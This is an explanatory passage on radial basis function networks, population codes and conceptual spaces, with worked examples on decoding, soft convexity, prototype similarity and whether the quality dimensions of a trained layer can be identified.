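The fine detector separates 0.5 from 0.6, while the coarse one responds almost equally to all values up to 0.8, so what a later unit learns through the coarse detector carries over to distant values. Balkenius reports that using several scales also speeds up learning. In a spatial decision task, learning time grew with the logarithm of the number of states instead of with the number itself.

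### Recovering a value from the activities

Take three detectors with centres 0, 0.5 and 1, all with width 0.25, and a stimulus of 0.6.

| Centre | Distance to stimulus | Activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.923 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.278 |

None of these activities is 0.6, but any two of them are enough to work it out. For the last two detectors, the squares of p cancel in the logarithm of the ratio:

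ln(R₃ / R₂) = ((p − 0.5)² − (p − 1)²) / (2 × 0.25²) = 8(p − 0.75)

The logarithm of 0.278/0.923 is −1.2, so p = 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.6.

A simpler method is to average the centres, weighted by the activities. This gives 0.74/1.26, or about 0.59. The average is slightly off because there are no detectors beyond 0 and 1 to balance those inside the range. For example, it gives 0.06 for a stimulus of 0.

Both methods need the centres, and the log ratio also needs the width. Someone who believed the width was 0.5 would calculate a stimulus of 0.15 from the same two activities. They could detect the mistake from the remaining detector, whose activity should then be 0.96 but is 0.056. But if the centres were 0, 1 and 2, the width 0.5 and the stimulus 1.2, all three activities would be the same as in the table. So the activities alone determine where the stimulus lies relative to the centres, but not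 the scale of measurement or whether the quality is pitch or weight.

An engineer who placed the centres knows how the units are tuned, but anyone studying a layer that somebody else trained has to measure the tuning by presenting known stimuli and recording the responses. To choose those stimuli, they must already have an idea of which quality to vary.

In Balkenius's account, the activities of all neurons span one large space, and a quality dimension is a subspace of it. One can recover the dimension only if its detectors form a basis for that subspace, meaning a set of vectors that can be combined in exactly one way to give each point in it. This general condition is meant to exclude gaps and ambiguities. With only the detector at 0.5, for example, the values 0.4 and 0.6 would both produce an activity of 0.923.

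Taken literally, the condition does not fit Gaussian detectors. As the stimulus goes from 0 to 1, the three activities go from (1, 0.14, 0) through (0.14, 1, 0.14) to (0, 0.14, 1). These points form a curve, but a linear subspace is flat. No stimulus produces the point halfway between the two ends, (0.5, 0.14, 0.5). The stimulus value can still be recovered as long as each value has its own pattern of activity. Without noise, two detectors of equal width are enough, although in practice a value far from both centres would produce activities too faint to read.

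Balkenius also describes a "more beautiful, though possibly less accurate" model, which replaces the Gaussians with an orthogonal wavelet basis. Wavelets are short waves of different lengths and positions, so they too cover a dimension at several scales. A value is then a spike at one point on the dimension, represented by the list of wavelet components that add up to it.

A coarse example uses the simplest wavelets, which are step-shaped, and divides the range from 0 to 1 into quarters. The value 0.6 becomes a spike in the third quarter, (0, 0, 1, 0). Three components build it:

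- the average, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)
- a coarse wavelet that contrasts the two halves, (−0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25)
- a fine wavelet that contrasts the last two quarters, (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5)

Adding the wavelet components together reproduces the spike, and using more wavelets would locate it more precisely. The wavelets form a basis in the exact sense of the word, and decoding needs no logarithms. However, wavelet components can be negative, while firing rates cannot, and decoding still requires knowing which unit stands for which wavelet.

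### Selecting a dimension

People can describe the same colour by its hue and brightness or by its amounts of red, green and blue, and can switch between these descriptions. Balkenius suggests that they use attention to switch. A priming signal raises the activity of all the cells that code one dimension, so that this dimension dominates later processing. The signal could also serve as a symbol for the whole dimension. If it primes only some of the cells, it selects a range of values, such as the reds.

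Balkenius did not simulate this mechanism, but it would matter for interpretation. If a network contained a signal that reached exactly the hue detectors, its wiring would mark them as a group. Without such a signal, the grouping may exist only in the description given by whoever measured the tuning.

Lieto and colleagues extend the proposal to integral dimensions and interpret several sets of RBF units as a space with several groups of integral dimensions. Balkenius's essay does not discuss integrality, and its formula covers one dimension at a time. The extension is easy to build with units whose centres are pairs of values. A unit centred on a particular hue and saturation responds to both together, and neither value can be recovered from its activity alone. But an engineer could equally give units centres for size and hue, which are separable in human perception. Joint tuning therefore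 shows that a network codes two qualities together, but it does not show that the qualities are integral for people.

### Population codes in the brain

Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016) generalise the idea, proposing that the high-dimensional space of neural activity implicitly codes low-dimensional psychological spaces through population codes, in which many tuned neurons jointly represent a value. They consider it equally valid to view each neuron separately, as a detector with a prototype, or to view the whole pattern of activity as one point in a space.

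Their first example is the motor cortex. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, recorded 475 cells that each fired most before and during arm movements in a preferred direction. *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* gives the standard model of such a cell:

rate = b + k cos(θ − θ_PD)

where θ is the direction of the movement, θ_PD the preferred direction, b the average rate and k the largest increase above it. To decode the movement, one draws an arrow for each cell in its preferred direction, makes its length proportional to the cell's rate, and adds up the arrows. The result is the population vector.

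Suppose four cells prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with b = 20 and k = 10. For a movement at 30 degrees, they fire at 28.7, 25, 11.3 and 15. The arrows add up to 17.3 along the horizontal axis and 10 along the vertical one, so the decoded direction is 30 degrees. If the recording misses the last cell, the vertical sum becomes 25 and the decoded direction becomes 55 degrees. Like the weighted average of the centres, the population vector works well only if the preferred values are evenly spread. Computing it also requires knowing every cell's preferred direction.

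The second example is face perception. Young and Yamane (1992), in *Sparse population coding of faces in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that populations of cells in one area of the monkey brain carry information about faces' physical properties, while populations in another carry information about such things as familiarity. According to Balkenius and Gärdenfors, two dimensions explained most of the variation in each area, and faces close together in this space had similar hair and overall shapes.

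Balkenius and Gärdenfors attach little importance to the finding of two dimensions. They expect that monkeys would use more dimensions if they had to tell more faces apart, and they attribute the two dimensions in the motor data to movements in a plane. That explanation does not fit the 1988 study they cite, in which monkeys reached freely in three dimensions and the population code was also three-dimensional. But the study still supports their general point that the number of dimensions found in an experiment depends on what the experimenter varies.

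Later work on faces challenges the idea of a tuned detector. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, described faces as points in a many-dimensional space and found that each face cell's firing rate is proportional to the face's position along a single axis. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes this as r = c·f + c₀, where f lists the features of the face, c holds the cell's weight for each feature and c₀ is a constant. Such a cell has no preferred face. If its weights for two features are equal, a face with the values 3 and 1 gets the same response as one with the values 1 and 3. Chang and Tsao confirmed this by constructing very different-looking faces that produced identical responses in a single cell.

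So Balkenius was too quick to conclude that no such cell signals a position on a dimension. It is less clear whether the dimension is a quality, because a cell's axis may mix the width of the face, the position of the eyes and the texture of the skin in proportions that no word describes. The population is still necessary, because one axis carries little information about a face. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on the paper, object that researchers had proposed population coding of individual faces long before, and that hardly anyone had seriously defended the rival idea of one neuron per face.

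Other studies also favour graded responses along an axis, though not everywhere. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports roughly linear responses along an axis in V4, an earlier visual area whose cells respond to many kinds of images. Carlin and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, scanned people as they looked at 24 faces. A model with steadily rising responses fitted the responses of the brain's face area better than one with a detector for each example, but a model that only filtered the images fitted them about as well. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* notes that highly selective cells of the kind Balkenius had in mind exist, for instance in the human hippocampus.

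Whether a cell's responses form a peak or a slope depends partly on the choice of coordinates. A motor cell's cosine curve has a peak when plotted against the angle of the movement, so the cell looks like a detector. But the cosine of the angle between two directions is also the projection of one onto the other. The same firing rates therefore form a slope, like those of Chang and Tsao's face cells, when plotted against the movement's horizontal and vertical components.

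Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that even the axis of a face cell can change. They showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. For about the first 100 milliseconds, the cells used the same axis for faces as for objects, which serves to detect a face. Then the code for faces changed within 20 milliseconds. In one of the two areas they studied, 62% of the cells reversed their tuning along the two main dimensions, and new tuning to finer facial features appeared. A decoder that kept using the early axes would read the later responses backwards along those two dimensions. Balkenius's formula assumes that each Gᵢ stays the same, which is a safe assumption for a trained RBF network but evidently not for this part of the brain.

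### Who decodes the dimension

Every calculation so far has relied on a person who knows the centres, widths or preferred directions and uses them to decode the value. Balkenius and Gärdenfors concede that the brain contains no such decoder. It does not need to decode its population codes until the last stage, when they produce movements, and the low-dimensional space appears only when a researcher reduces the dimensionality of the data. This raises the question of whether the dimension is in the network or only in the observer's description.

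A model by Deneve and Pouget shows how a network can work without decoding. Its task is to look at the left or right part of an object that may appear anywhere and at any angle. The input varies in four ways (two for position, one for orientation, one for the instruction), and the output is a point in two dimensions. Between them is a hidden layer of tuned units, none of which holds the orientation as a number. The output is a weighted sum of these units' activities.

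The three detectors from the worked example can do the same on a small scale. Suppose an output unit gives them the weights −1, 0 and 1. For the stimulus 0.6, its output is 0.278 − 0.056 = 0.222, and as the stimulus moves from 0 to 1, the output rises steadily from −1 to 1. The output tracks the quality even though the unit has no access to the centres, because the weights increase in the same order as the centres. With the weights 1, −1 and 1, the unit would respond in the same way to both ends of the dimension and differently to the middle. An observer could still recover 0.6 from the hidden layer, but the output unit would not be using the order of the values.

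Observers can also decode more information than the system uses, so a decoder's precision doesn't show how well the system uses that information. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* (Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues, 2025) describes how a leech bends away from a touch. Four pressure-sensitive neurons, with preferred locations spread evenly around the body, code where the touch was. Researchers could decode the location from these neurons with a typical error of 3% of the body's circumference, while the leech's bending was accurate only to 8%.

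The best evidence that an ordinary trained network can use such a code comes from a language model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. They found ten features, each a direction in activation space, that respond to different ranges of this count. For example, one is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. Nobody designed the model this way, but the features closely resemble Balkenius's collection of detectors, except that each feature is a combination of units and those for higher counts respond to wider ranges.

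A linear formula fitted to the model's activations predicts the count very well, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), even though the model does not store the count as a position on a straight line. The formula's success shows that the count can be recovered from the activations, as 0.6 could be from the three activities, but not how the model stores it.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore intervened in the model. At the end of a line with 42 characters, they replaced the part of the activations that carries the count with its average for other counts, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. They also found that certain attention heads later in the model, components that relate one position in the text to another, use the code to compare the current count with the width of the previous line. Each head transforms the codes for the count and the width so that they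 match when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads do this with different offsets, so each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line. The comparison produces another population code, for the number of characters left, without the model having to turn either pattern into a single number.

In this case the dimension is in the network, because the heads' weights work only if the patterns for successive counts are arranged in order. The observer supplies the numerals and the name of the quantity. Gurnee and colleagues first looked for other quantities, such as a mixture of position and line width, and made little progress until they had examined the features. And character count is an easy case, because a researcher can calculate it for any text, which is impossible for a quality that nobody has identified yet.

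## How radial basis function networks form categories and measure similarity

A group of tuned units can code a quality, but Balkenius calls dimensions useless unless they also support categorisation. In an RBF network, each category has its own output unit, which computes a weighted sum of the hidden units' responses to give the input's degree of membership. Whether the category is convex depends on the learned weights and on how widely the hidden units respond.

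### Learning the output weights

Balkenius suggests training the weights with the delta rule, which changes each weight after every example:

new weight = w + η (t − y) a

Here t is the correct output (1 for a member of the category, 0 for a non-member), y is the network's actual output, a is the activity of the unit and η is the learning rate. A unit that was inactive during the example keeps its old weight.

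Suppose a network has two units of width 0.2, centred at 0.3 and 0.7, with initial weights of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5. The first example is a category member at 0.3, where the units' activities are 1 and 0.135. The output is 0, so the error is 1 and the weights become 0.5 and 0.068. The second example is a member at 0.7. The output there is already 0.135 because the first example raised both weights, and the correction brings the weights to 0.56 and 0.50. If the two examples keep alternating, both weights approach 0.88, which gives an output of 1 for each example. The output at 0.5 is then 1.07, although the network has never had an example there.

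### Soft convexity

Balkenius describes this kind of generalisation with a soft categorisation function S, which gives every stimulus a membership between 0 and 1. The function shows soft convexity if there is a threshold T > 0 such that, whenever two stimuli x and y both have memberships above T, so does every point between them.

Balkenius contrasts soft convexity with two other patterns that could follow from learning two members, A and B. In local generalisation, membership falls off around each example independently. In strict convexity, every point between A and B is a full member. Soft convexity is intermediate, because learning raises membership everywhere between A and B, but membership still peaks at the two examples.

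The simulation used one quality dimension and 70 cells at 5 scales, with positive examples at 0.3 and 0.7. The network generalised to the points between them, and Balkenius marks a threshold at which the learned category is convex. When the network also learned a counterexample at 0.5, soft convexity disappeared.

The mixture of scales helps to explain both results. A coarse unit of width 0.5, centred at 0.5, has an activity of 0.92 at each positive example, so its weight rises, which increases the output at 0.5 even more than at the examples themselves. A fine unit with the same centre and a width of 0.05 has an activity of only 0.0003 at the positive examples, so they barely change its weight, but it is fully active at the counterexample. In the two-unit network above, adding this fine unit with a weight of −1.07 would reduce the output at 0.5 to 0 and leave the outputs at 0.3 and 0.7 practically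 unchanged.

When it has few examples, an RBF network forms convex categories by default. This fits Gärdenfors's argument that convexity makes concepts easier to learn. Contrary examples can still lead the network to form non-convex categories, since it can approximate any division of its input space.

### Why the width matters

The default also depends on the width of the units. Suppose the units are again centred at 0.3 and 0.7, and both weights are fixed at 1. The midpoint is 0.2 from each centre, so each unit contributes exp(−0.2² / 2σ²) there, where σ is the width. This contribution is 0.135 for a width of 0.1 and 0.607 for a width of 0.2.

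| Width | Sum at 0.3 or 0.7 | Sum at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 1.21 |

Membership falls steeply between the examples when the units are narrow, but peaks at the midpoint when they are wide. Two equal Gaussians merge into a single peak once their width is at least half the distance between their centres, which here is 0.2.

The width therefore determines which psychological theory of concepts the network resembles. As Lieto and colleagues explain, prototype theories hold that people store a concept as its best instance, while exemplar theories hold that they store the individual cases they have met. The narrow units behave like stored exemplars, and the wide ones produce a prototype at 0.5 that matches neither example. Experiments suggest that people use both kinds of representation, which is an argument for using several widths in one network.

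### Repairing the definition

Every category meets the definition of soft convexity as written. The definition requires only that some positive threshold exist, and a threshold of 1 always works. Membership never exceeds 1, so no points lie above that threshold and no pair can violate the condition. The category with the counterexample therefore also meets the definition, although Balkenius says that it is not softly convex.

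Requiring a threshold that keeps the trained positive examples inside the category fixes the problem. In the counterexample, if the network has learned all three examples exactly, the membership is 1 at 0.3 and 0.7 and 0 at 0.5. Every threshold that keeps 0.3 and 0.7 inside then leaves 0.5 outside, so the category correctly fails.

The repaired definition is still lenient in one dimension. With a threshold of 0.2, the narrow Gaussians pass because their sum never drops below 0.27 between the examples. Yet they are a clear case of local generalisation, with two separate slopes that overlap. To tell the patterns apart, one has to fix the threshold beforehand, for example at 0.5, where the narrow Gaussians fail and the wide ones pass.

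A low threshold does not help in two dimensions. With the narrow units at (0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0) and the threshold again at 0.2, the points (0.3, 0.15) and (0.7, 0.15) both have a membership of 0.32, but the point halfway between them has only 0.09. The category is shaped like a peanut, and lowering the threshold enlarges it without removing the narrow middle. Most concepts involve more than one dimension, so the success of the one-dimensional simulation does not automatically carry over to them.

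*From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024), a formal version of Gärdenfors's theory, sets a stricter standard. It requires the membership function C to be log-concave, which means that for any two points x and y and any p between 0 and 1,

C(px + (1 − p)y) ≥ C(x)^p · C(y)^(1 − p)

The points above any threshold therefore form a convex region. The sum of the two Gaussians is log-concave, in any number of dimensions, if their width is at least half the distance between their centres. Dividing the sum by its maximum keeps it between 0 and 1 and does not affect this condition. But log-concavity rules out even a shallow dip between two equally good examples, which Balkenius allows. Whether allowing the dip is an advantage depends on whether people find the cases they have met more typical than the untested ones in between.

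### The chorus of prototypes

The activities of the tuned units can also serve as a description of the input, without an output layer. Edelman (1994), in *Representation, Similarity, and the Chorus of Prototypes*, proposed that a visual system represents things by the joint activity of many coarsely tuned detectors. The distances between these patterns should be enough to recover how the things themselves differ.

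Edelman and Shahbazi (2012), in *Renewing the respect for similarity*, define the chorus transform of an input x as the list of its distances to n prototypes, up to a constant factor:

CT(x) = (‖x − p₁‖, ‖x − p₂‖, …, ‖x − pₙ‖)

An RBF network has been compared to a land survey, which fixes the position of a point by its distances to a few landmarks. The network works in much the same way, but uses activities instead of distances.

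The distances in the earlier colour example form such a code, with red at (8, 0) and yellow at (0, 6) as the prototypes. The code, which lists the distance to red and then to yellow, is (2.83, 7.21) for brick, (7.81, 2.24) for amber and (8, 6) for grey.

In Edelman and Shahbazi's account, a prototype can consist of several stored images. As an object turns around an axis, its views form a closed curve in the space of possible images, and a few stored views are enough to fill in the rest. A group of RBF units, each tuned to one view, can thus act as a single detector for the object from any side. The outputs of several such detectors locate a new object among familiar ones, for example a goose between a duck and a chicken.

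### What the chorus transform preserves

Balkenius and Gärdenfors claim, based on Edelman's work, that the transform preserves Voronoi tessellations of the input space and roughly preserves distances, but each claim holds only under certain conditions.

The codes based on the two colour prototypes preserve distances between colours poorly. Brick and amber are 5 apart, but their codes are 7.0 apart. Grey and vivid orange are 11.3 apart, but their codes are only 2.25 apart. Some distinct colours even have identical codes. The fairly vivid orange at (5.76, 7.68) has the same code as grey because the two colours are mirror images across the line through the prototypes, so both lie 8 from red and 6 from yellow.

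A third prototype off that line would give every colour in the plane its own code. In a space of d dimensions, d + 1 prototypes are enough if they do not all lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension. But Edelman and Shahbazi use the transform to reduce the number of dimensions, so they want far fewer than d + 1 prototypes. Some inputs must then share a code, and the transform can preserve distances only for a restricted set of inputs.

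Edelman and Shahbazi state that the number of prototypes need grow only with the logarithm of the number of input dimensions, citing a theorem by Jean Bourgain. That theorem applies to a finite set of points and allows distortions that grow with the logarithm of the number of points. It also uses distances from each point to the nearest member of various groups, not just to single prototypes. The theorem therefore supports coding by distances, but it does not guarantee that a few individual prototypes will preserve the distances between all possible stimuli.

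Smooth families of stimuli are a more promising case. If the inputs vary in only three ways, for example, they fill only a three-dimensional part of the input space, and a few well-placed prototypes may be enough. In one test, Edelman and Shahbazi coded 2,000 two-object scenes by their similarities to ten object images and ten layouts. They moved one object by 10 to 50 pixels. The difference between the codes rose gradually with the displacement, and a straight line accounted for 72% of its variation.

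The claim about Voronoi borders holds exactly for the prototypes' own cells. The smallest distance in the code marks the nearest prototype, and the border between two cells consists of the inputs whose distances to the two prototypes are equal. With tuned units, the most active unit marks the nearest prototype only if all units have the same width. Suppose the red unit has a width of 8 and the yellow unit a width of 4. Muted orange, at (4, 4), is nearer to yellow, but it activates the red unit at 0.78 and the yellow unit at only 0.54. The units in Balkenius's multi-scale network differ in width by design, so choosing the most active unit would not reproduce the Voronoi cells.

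The claim can fail for categories whose prototypes are not part of the code. Suppose the categories are grey and vivid orange, but the code still measures distances only to red and yellow. The colour (5.76, 7.68) is 2.3 from vivid orange and 9.6 from grey, but it has the same code as grey, so any rule based on the code must classify it as grey. Balkenius and Gärdenfors partly allow for this when they write that category boundaries are "mostly preserved".

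They also conclude that a linear mapping from the code meets the requirement of convexity. This is right for some mappings. If no weight is negative, the points whose weighted sum of distances stays below a given limit form a convex region. For example, the colours whose distances to red and yellow add up to at most 12 form an ellipse. But the rule "at most twice as far from red as from yellow" is also linear in the two distances, and its region isn't convex, because it covers the whole plane except for a disc around yellow.

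The number of prototypes a network needs depends on what it has to tell apart. *The Canonical Distortion Measure for Vector Quantization and Function Approximation* (2019) gives an exact condition for a version of the chorus in which each prototype is a trained classifier. If every classifier of interest is a weighted sum of the same k features, and no smaller set of features would do, then one can choose k classifiers whose outputs determine the features, and every other classifier is a weighted sum of those k. For example, if one classifier computes h₁ and another computes h₁ + h₂, subtracting the first from the second gives a classifier that computes h₂. Gaussian units of equal width do not satisfy this condition exactly, because a weighted sum of finitely many of them can only approximate a unit with a new centre.

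### Normalised networks

Balkenius and Gärdenfors take a special interest in networks that divide the output by the total activity of the tuned units:

y = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

They note that mutual inhibition between neighbouring neurons may carry out this kind of normalisation, which is very common in the brain. The fractions aᵢ / (a₁ + … + aₙ) are never negative and add up to 1, so the output is a convex combination of the weights and cannot be lower than the smallest weight or higher than the largest.

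This makes interpolation stable. If the weights stand for arm movements, the network responds to a new target with a blend of its stored movements. However, it cannot extrapolate, so if its longest stored reach is 50 centimetres, it cannot produce a reach of 60 centimetres for any target.

A convex combination of outputs also doesn't guarantee a convex category. For example, a network with units of width 0.1 at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, weighted 1, 0 and 1, has a normalised output of 0.88 at 0.3 and 0.7 but only 0.21 at 0.5. The convex combination keeps all three values between 0 and 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 the category includes 0.3 and 0.7 and excludes the point midway between them.

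The category is convex in the narrower case where each category has a single prototype with an output weight of 1, the prototypes of other categories have a weight of 0, and all widths are equal. The largest output then belongs to the category with the nearest prototype. The squared terms cancel, so the border between two categories is straight, as it was between red and yellow. For any threshold, the inputs that push a category's output above it also form a convex region.

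Normalisation removes information about how far the input is from everything the network has learned. With a width of 4, grey activates the red unit at 0.14 and the yellow one at 0.32. These low activities indicate that grey is neither red nor yellow, but after normalisation the same input counts as 71% yellow. If all the weights are 1, normalisation makes every possible input a full member of the category. Units without normalisation can also accept inputs that don't belong to the category. Edelman and Shahbazi observe that RBF units are poor at rejecting false positives and suggest adding strong inhibition.

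### Chimeras

A network that outputs only the nearest category has trouble with things that fall between two categories. Lieto and colleagues give the example of a chimera, a lion with a goat's head, which they take to be equally far from the lion and goat prototypes. The chorus code keeps both distances, so it can represent the chimera as equally similar to a lion and a goat.

A colour can be equally far from two prototypes without being a mixture of them. The colour (4, 3) lies halfway between the red and yellow prototypes, 5 from each. The colour (7, 7) is 7.07 from each, and so is (1, −1), which is almost grey. A normalised network with equal widths gives the same output for all three, half red and half yellow. It would likewise classify both the chimera and a teapot as half lion and half goat if the teapot were equally unlike both animals. The unnormalised activities would distinguish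 the chimera from the teapot, because the teapot would barely activate either unit.

The chimera also may not be equidistant from the lion and the goat. Most of its body is a lion's, so a comparison of pixels would probably place it nearer to the lion. It lies in the middle only if the distance measure weights the head as heavily as the rest of the body. A goat with a lion's head could have the same pair of distances, since the distances don't specify which part came from which animal. Edelman and Shahbazi acknowledge that the original chorus did not cover objects made of parts, and they add a separate code for the layout of scenes with two objects.

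Lieto and colleagues relate the chimera to another puzzle, the polka-dot zebra, which is a poor example of a zebra but an excellent example of a polka-dot zebra. In the usual fuzzy logics this is impossible, because something cannot belong to "A and B" to a higher degree than it belongs to A. They solve this by representing the combined concept as the overlap of two regions, so an animal can lie at the centre of the overlap while being far from the centre of each region.

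This works for zebras and polka-dot things because the two regions overlap. The lion and goat cells of a Voronoi tessellation meet only at their border, so the chimera cannot be at the centre of an overlap. A position between two prototypes also doesn't explain the related case of the pet fish, which Chella and colleagues discuss. A typical pet is furry and a typical fish is greyish, but a goldfish is not half furry and half grey.

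### From sets of units to domains

Chella and colleagues also use RBF networks to explain where the domains of a conceptual space could come from. They interpret each set of RBF units as a group of integral dimensions, so several sets make several domains.

They credit this approach to the 2016 paper by Balkenius and Gärdenfors, while Lieto and colleagues describe it in the same words but credit Balkenius's earlier essay. Neither source contains the approach. The 2016 paper does not distinguish integral from separable dimensions or describe sets of sets of units. It mentions domains when it summarises Gärdenfors's theory, and it treats RBF networks as a way of mapping one space onto another. Chella, Frixione and Lieto therefore added the step from units to domains, and that step needs its own support.

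The measure of distance would have to provide part of that support. According to Edelman and Shahbazi, the psychologist Roger Shepard derived Manhattan distance for separable dimensions and Euclidean distance for integral ones. If two things differ by 3 on one dimension and by 4 on another, their Manhattan distance is 7 and their Euclidean distance is 5.

A single set of ordinary RBF units fits the integral case, because each unit responds to the Euclidean distance from its centre. But dividing the units into sets does not by itself produce the measure for the separable case. Suppose two inputs differ by 3 in the activities of the colour units and by 4 in those of the taste units. The Euclidean distance over the whole layer is 5, whether or not the units are divided into sets. To get 7, one has to measure the distance within each set and add the results. Balkenius and Gärdenfors instead compare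 population codes by the cosine of the angle between them, over the whole population. For their scenes, Edelman and Shahbazi do add separate distances, one for each of the two objects and one for the layout. They weight the three equally, which they acknowledge is a matter of choice.

Separate sets for colour and sweetness save units. With ten centres along each dimension, colour needs 1,000 units for its three dimensions and sweetness needs 10, for a total of 1,010. A single set covering all four dimensions would need 10,000.

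However, a separate set for each domain cannot represent some concepts that link domains. Suppose that apples are either green and sour or red and sweet, with a continuous range between these extremes. This concept is a narrow convex band in the combined space of colour and taste. With separate sets, the output is one number that depends on colour plus another that depends on taste. Green-sour and red-sweet should both exceed the threshold, and green-sweet and red-sour should not. But the outputs for the first two add up to the same total as the outputs for the last two, since both totals include the contributions of green, red, sour and sweet once each, so no choice of weights can put only the first two above the threshold.

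This is a serious limitation, because such correlations are part of a concept in Gärdenfors's full theory. A further layer could capture them with units that each respond to a particular combination of colour and taste. But by the rule Chella and colleagues propose, that layer would be one set of RBF units, and colour and taste would count as integral dimensions of a single domain.

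## Whether a trained layer has identifiable dimensions

Dividing the units of an RBF layer into sets does not determine which directions within a set are the quality dimensions. Several choices of axes may fit the activities of the trained layer equally well, in which case the dimensions cannot be identified from the activities alone.

### Distances without axes

A Gaussian unit is isotropic if its width is the same in every direction. Its activity then depends only on the distance between the input x and the centre c. A rotation R does not change lengths, so

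‖Rx − Rc‖ = ‖R(x − c)‖ = ‖x − c‖

and rotating all inputs and centres together leaves every activity in the layer as it was. The activities fix how far things are from each other, but not which way the axes run.

A centre at (1, 2) and an input at (4, 6) differ by 3 on one axis and by 4 on the other, so they are 5 apart, and a unit of width 5 has an activity of 0.61. If we rotate the plane by moving each point (x, y) to (0.8x − 0.6y, 0.6x + 0.8y), the centre lands on (−0.4, 2.2) and the input on (−0.4, 7.2). They are still 5 apart, so the activity is unchanged, but they now differ on only one axis. We therefore cannot tell from the activities whether two stimuli differ in one quality or in two.

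Unequal widths along the axes break this symmetry. With widths σ₁ and σ₂, and differences d₁ and d₂ from the centre, the activity is

a = exp(−½ (d₁²/σ₁² + d₂²/σ₂²))

| Difference from the centre | Widths 5 and 5 | Widths 3 and 4 | Widths 4 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 4) | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| (0, 5) | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| (0, 5.66) | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

The rotation turns the difference (3, 4) into (0, 5), which changes the activity of a unit with widths 3 and 4 from 0.37 to 0.46. However, if all units share these widths, another ambiguity remains. Dividing the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 4 makes the units isotropic again, and a rotation in the rescaled plane can turn (3, 4) into (0, 5.66) in the original coordinates while the activity stays at 0.37. Adding units with widths 4 and 3 removes this ambiguity, because the same change lowers their activity from 0.31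 to 0.17. The only linear changes that preserve the activities of both kinds of unit are flips of an axis.

A unit that responded to Manhattan distance would also distinguish the axes, because (3, 4) is 7 from the centre and (0, 5) is 5, although both are 5 away in Euclidean distance. Manhattan distance suits separable dimensions and Euclidean distance suits integral ones, so the rotation problem arises mainly inside a domain. It may be less serious there, since people can switch between descriptions of a colour and rotation does not affect convexity. But we cannot identify hue as a dimension from an isotropic layer alone.

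### Axes without distances

An ordinary hidden layer passes its activities h to the next layer through a matrix of weights W. For any invertible matrix A, replacing h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹ leaves the next layer's input unchanged, because WA⁻¹Ah = Wh.

The XOR network's output is h₁ − 2h₂. If we replace the coordinates h₁ and h₂ with g₁ = h₁ − 2h₂ and g₂ = h₂, the output is g₁.

| Input | (h₁, h₂) | (g₁, g₂) | Output |
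| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) were √5 apart, the largest distance between any pair. In the new coordinates they are 1 apart, no further than (0, 0) and (1, 0). A general linear change therefore alters distances as well as axes, though it keeps straight lines straight and convex regions convex.

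Paul Smolensky distinguished neural coordinates from conceptual coordinates in a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). Neural coordinates list the activity of each unit. Conceptual coordinates list how strongly each of several patterns of activity is present, where each pattern stands for a concept. For example, suppose the pattern for one concept is (1, 1) and the pattern for another is (1, −1). The state (3, 1) in neural coordinates is twice the first pattern plus once the second, so its conceptual coordinates are (2, 1). A layer can therefore have meaningful dimensions even if none of its units has a meaning. In a purely linear network, both descriptions work equally well, because translating between them only replaces one weight matrix with another.

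Most networks, however, also apply a nonlinear function φ, such as max(0, z), to each unit separately. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear changes survive this step. A change A made before φ survives only if some linear change B after φ has the same effect:

φ(Az) = Bφ(z) for every z

Suppose A replaces two numbers with their sum and their difference. The function max(0, z) turns both (1, −1) and (1, −2) into (1, 0). If A is applied first, the two points become (0, 2) and (−1, 3), which the function turns into (0, 2) and (0, 3). No B applied after the function can turn (1, 0) into both of these, so B cannot reproduce the effect of A. For max(0, z), the only changes that can be reproduced afterward are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. *Relative Representations*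 (2024) states that for two other common functions, GELU and the sigmoid, the reproducible changes also consist only of reordering and rescaling.

So a layer of this kind has preferred axes but no fixed distances. In the XOR network, making h₂ ten times as large and changing its output weight from −2 to −0.2 leaves the outputs the same, but the distance between (0, 0) and (1, 1) grows from 2.2 to 10.2. A conceptual space needs both axes and distances to be fixed, and an isotropic RBF layer fixes only the distances. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports a proposal to treat layers as equivalent if they differ only by changes like this rescaling, and to compare networks with measures that these changes don't affect, which excludes raw Euclidean distance in a hidden layer.

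Godfrey and colleagues speculate that the preferred axes may justify the common practice of interpreting single units rather than arbitrary combinations. These axes make it reasonable to ask what a single unit represents. But the weights before the nonlinearity can mix size and hue in any proportion, so a preferred axis need not correspond to a single quality.

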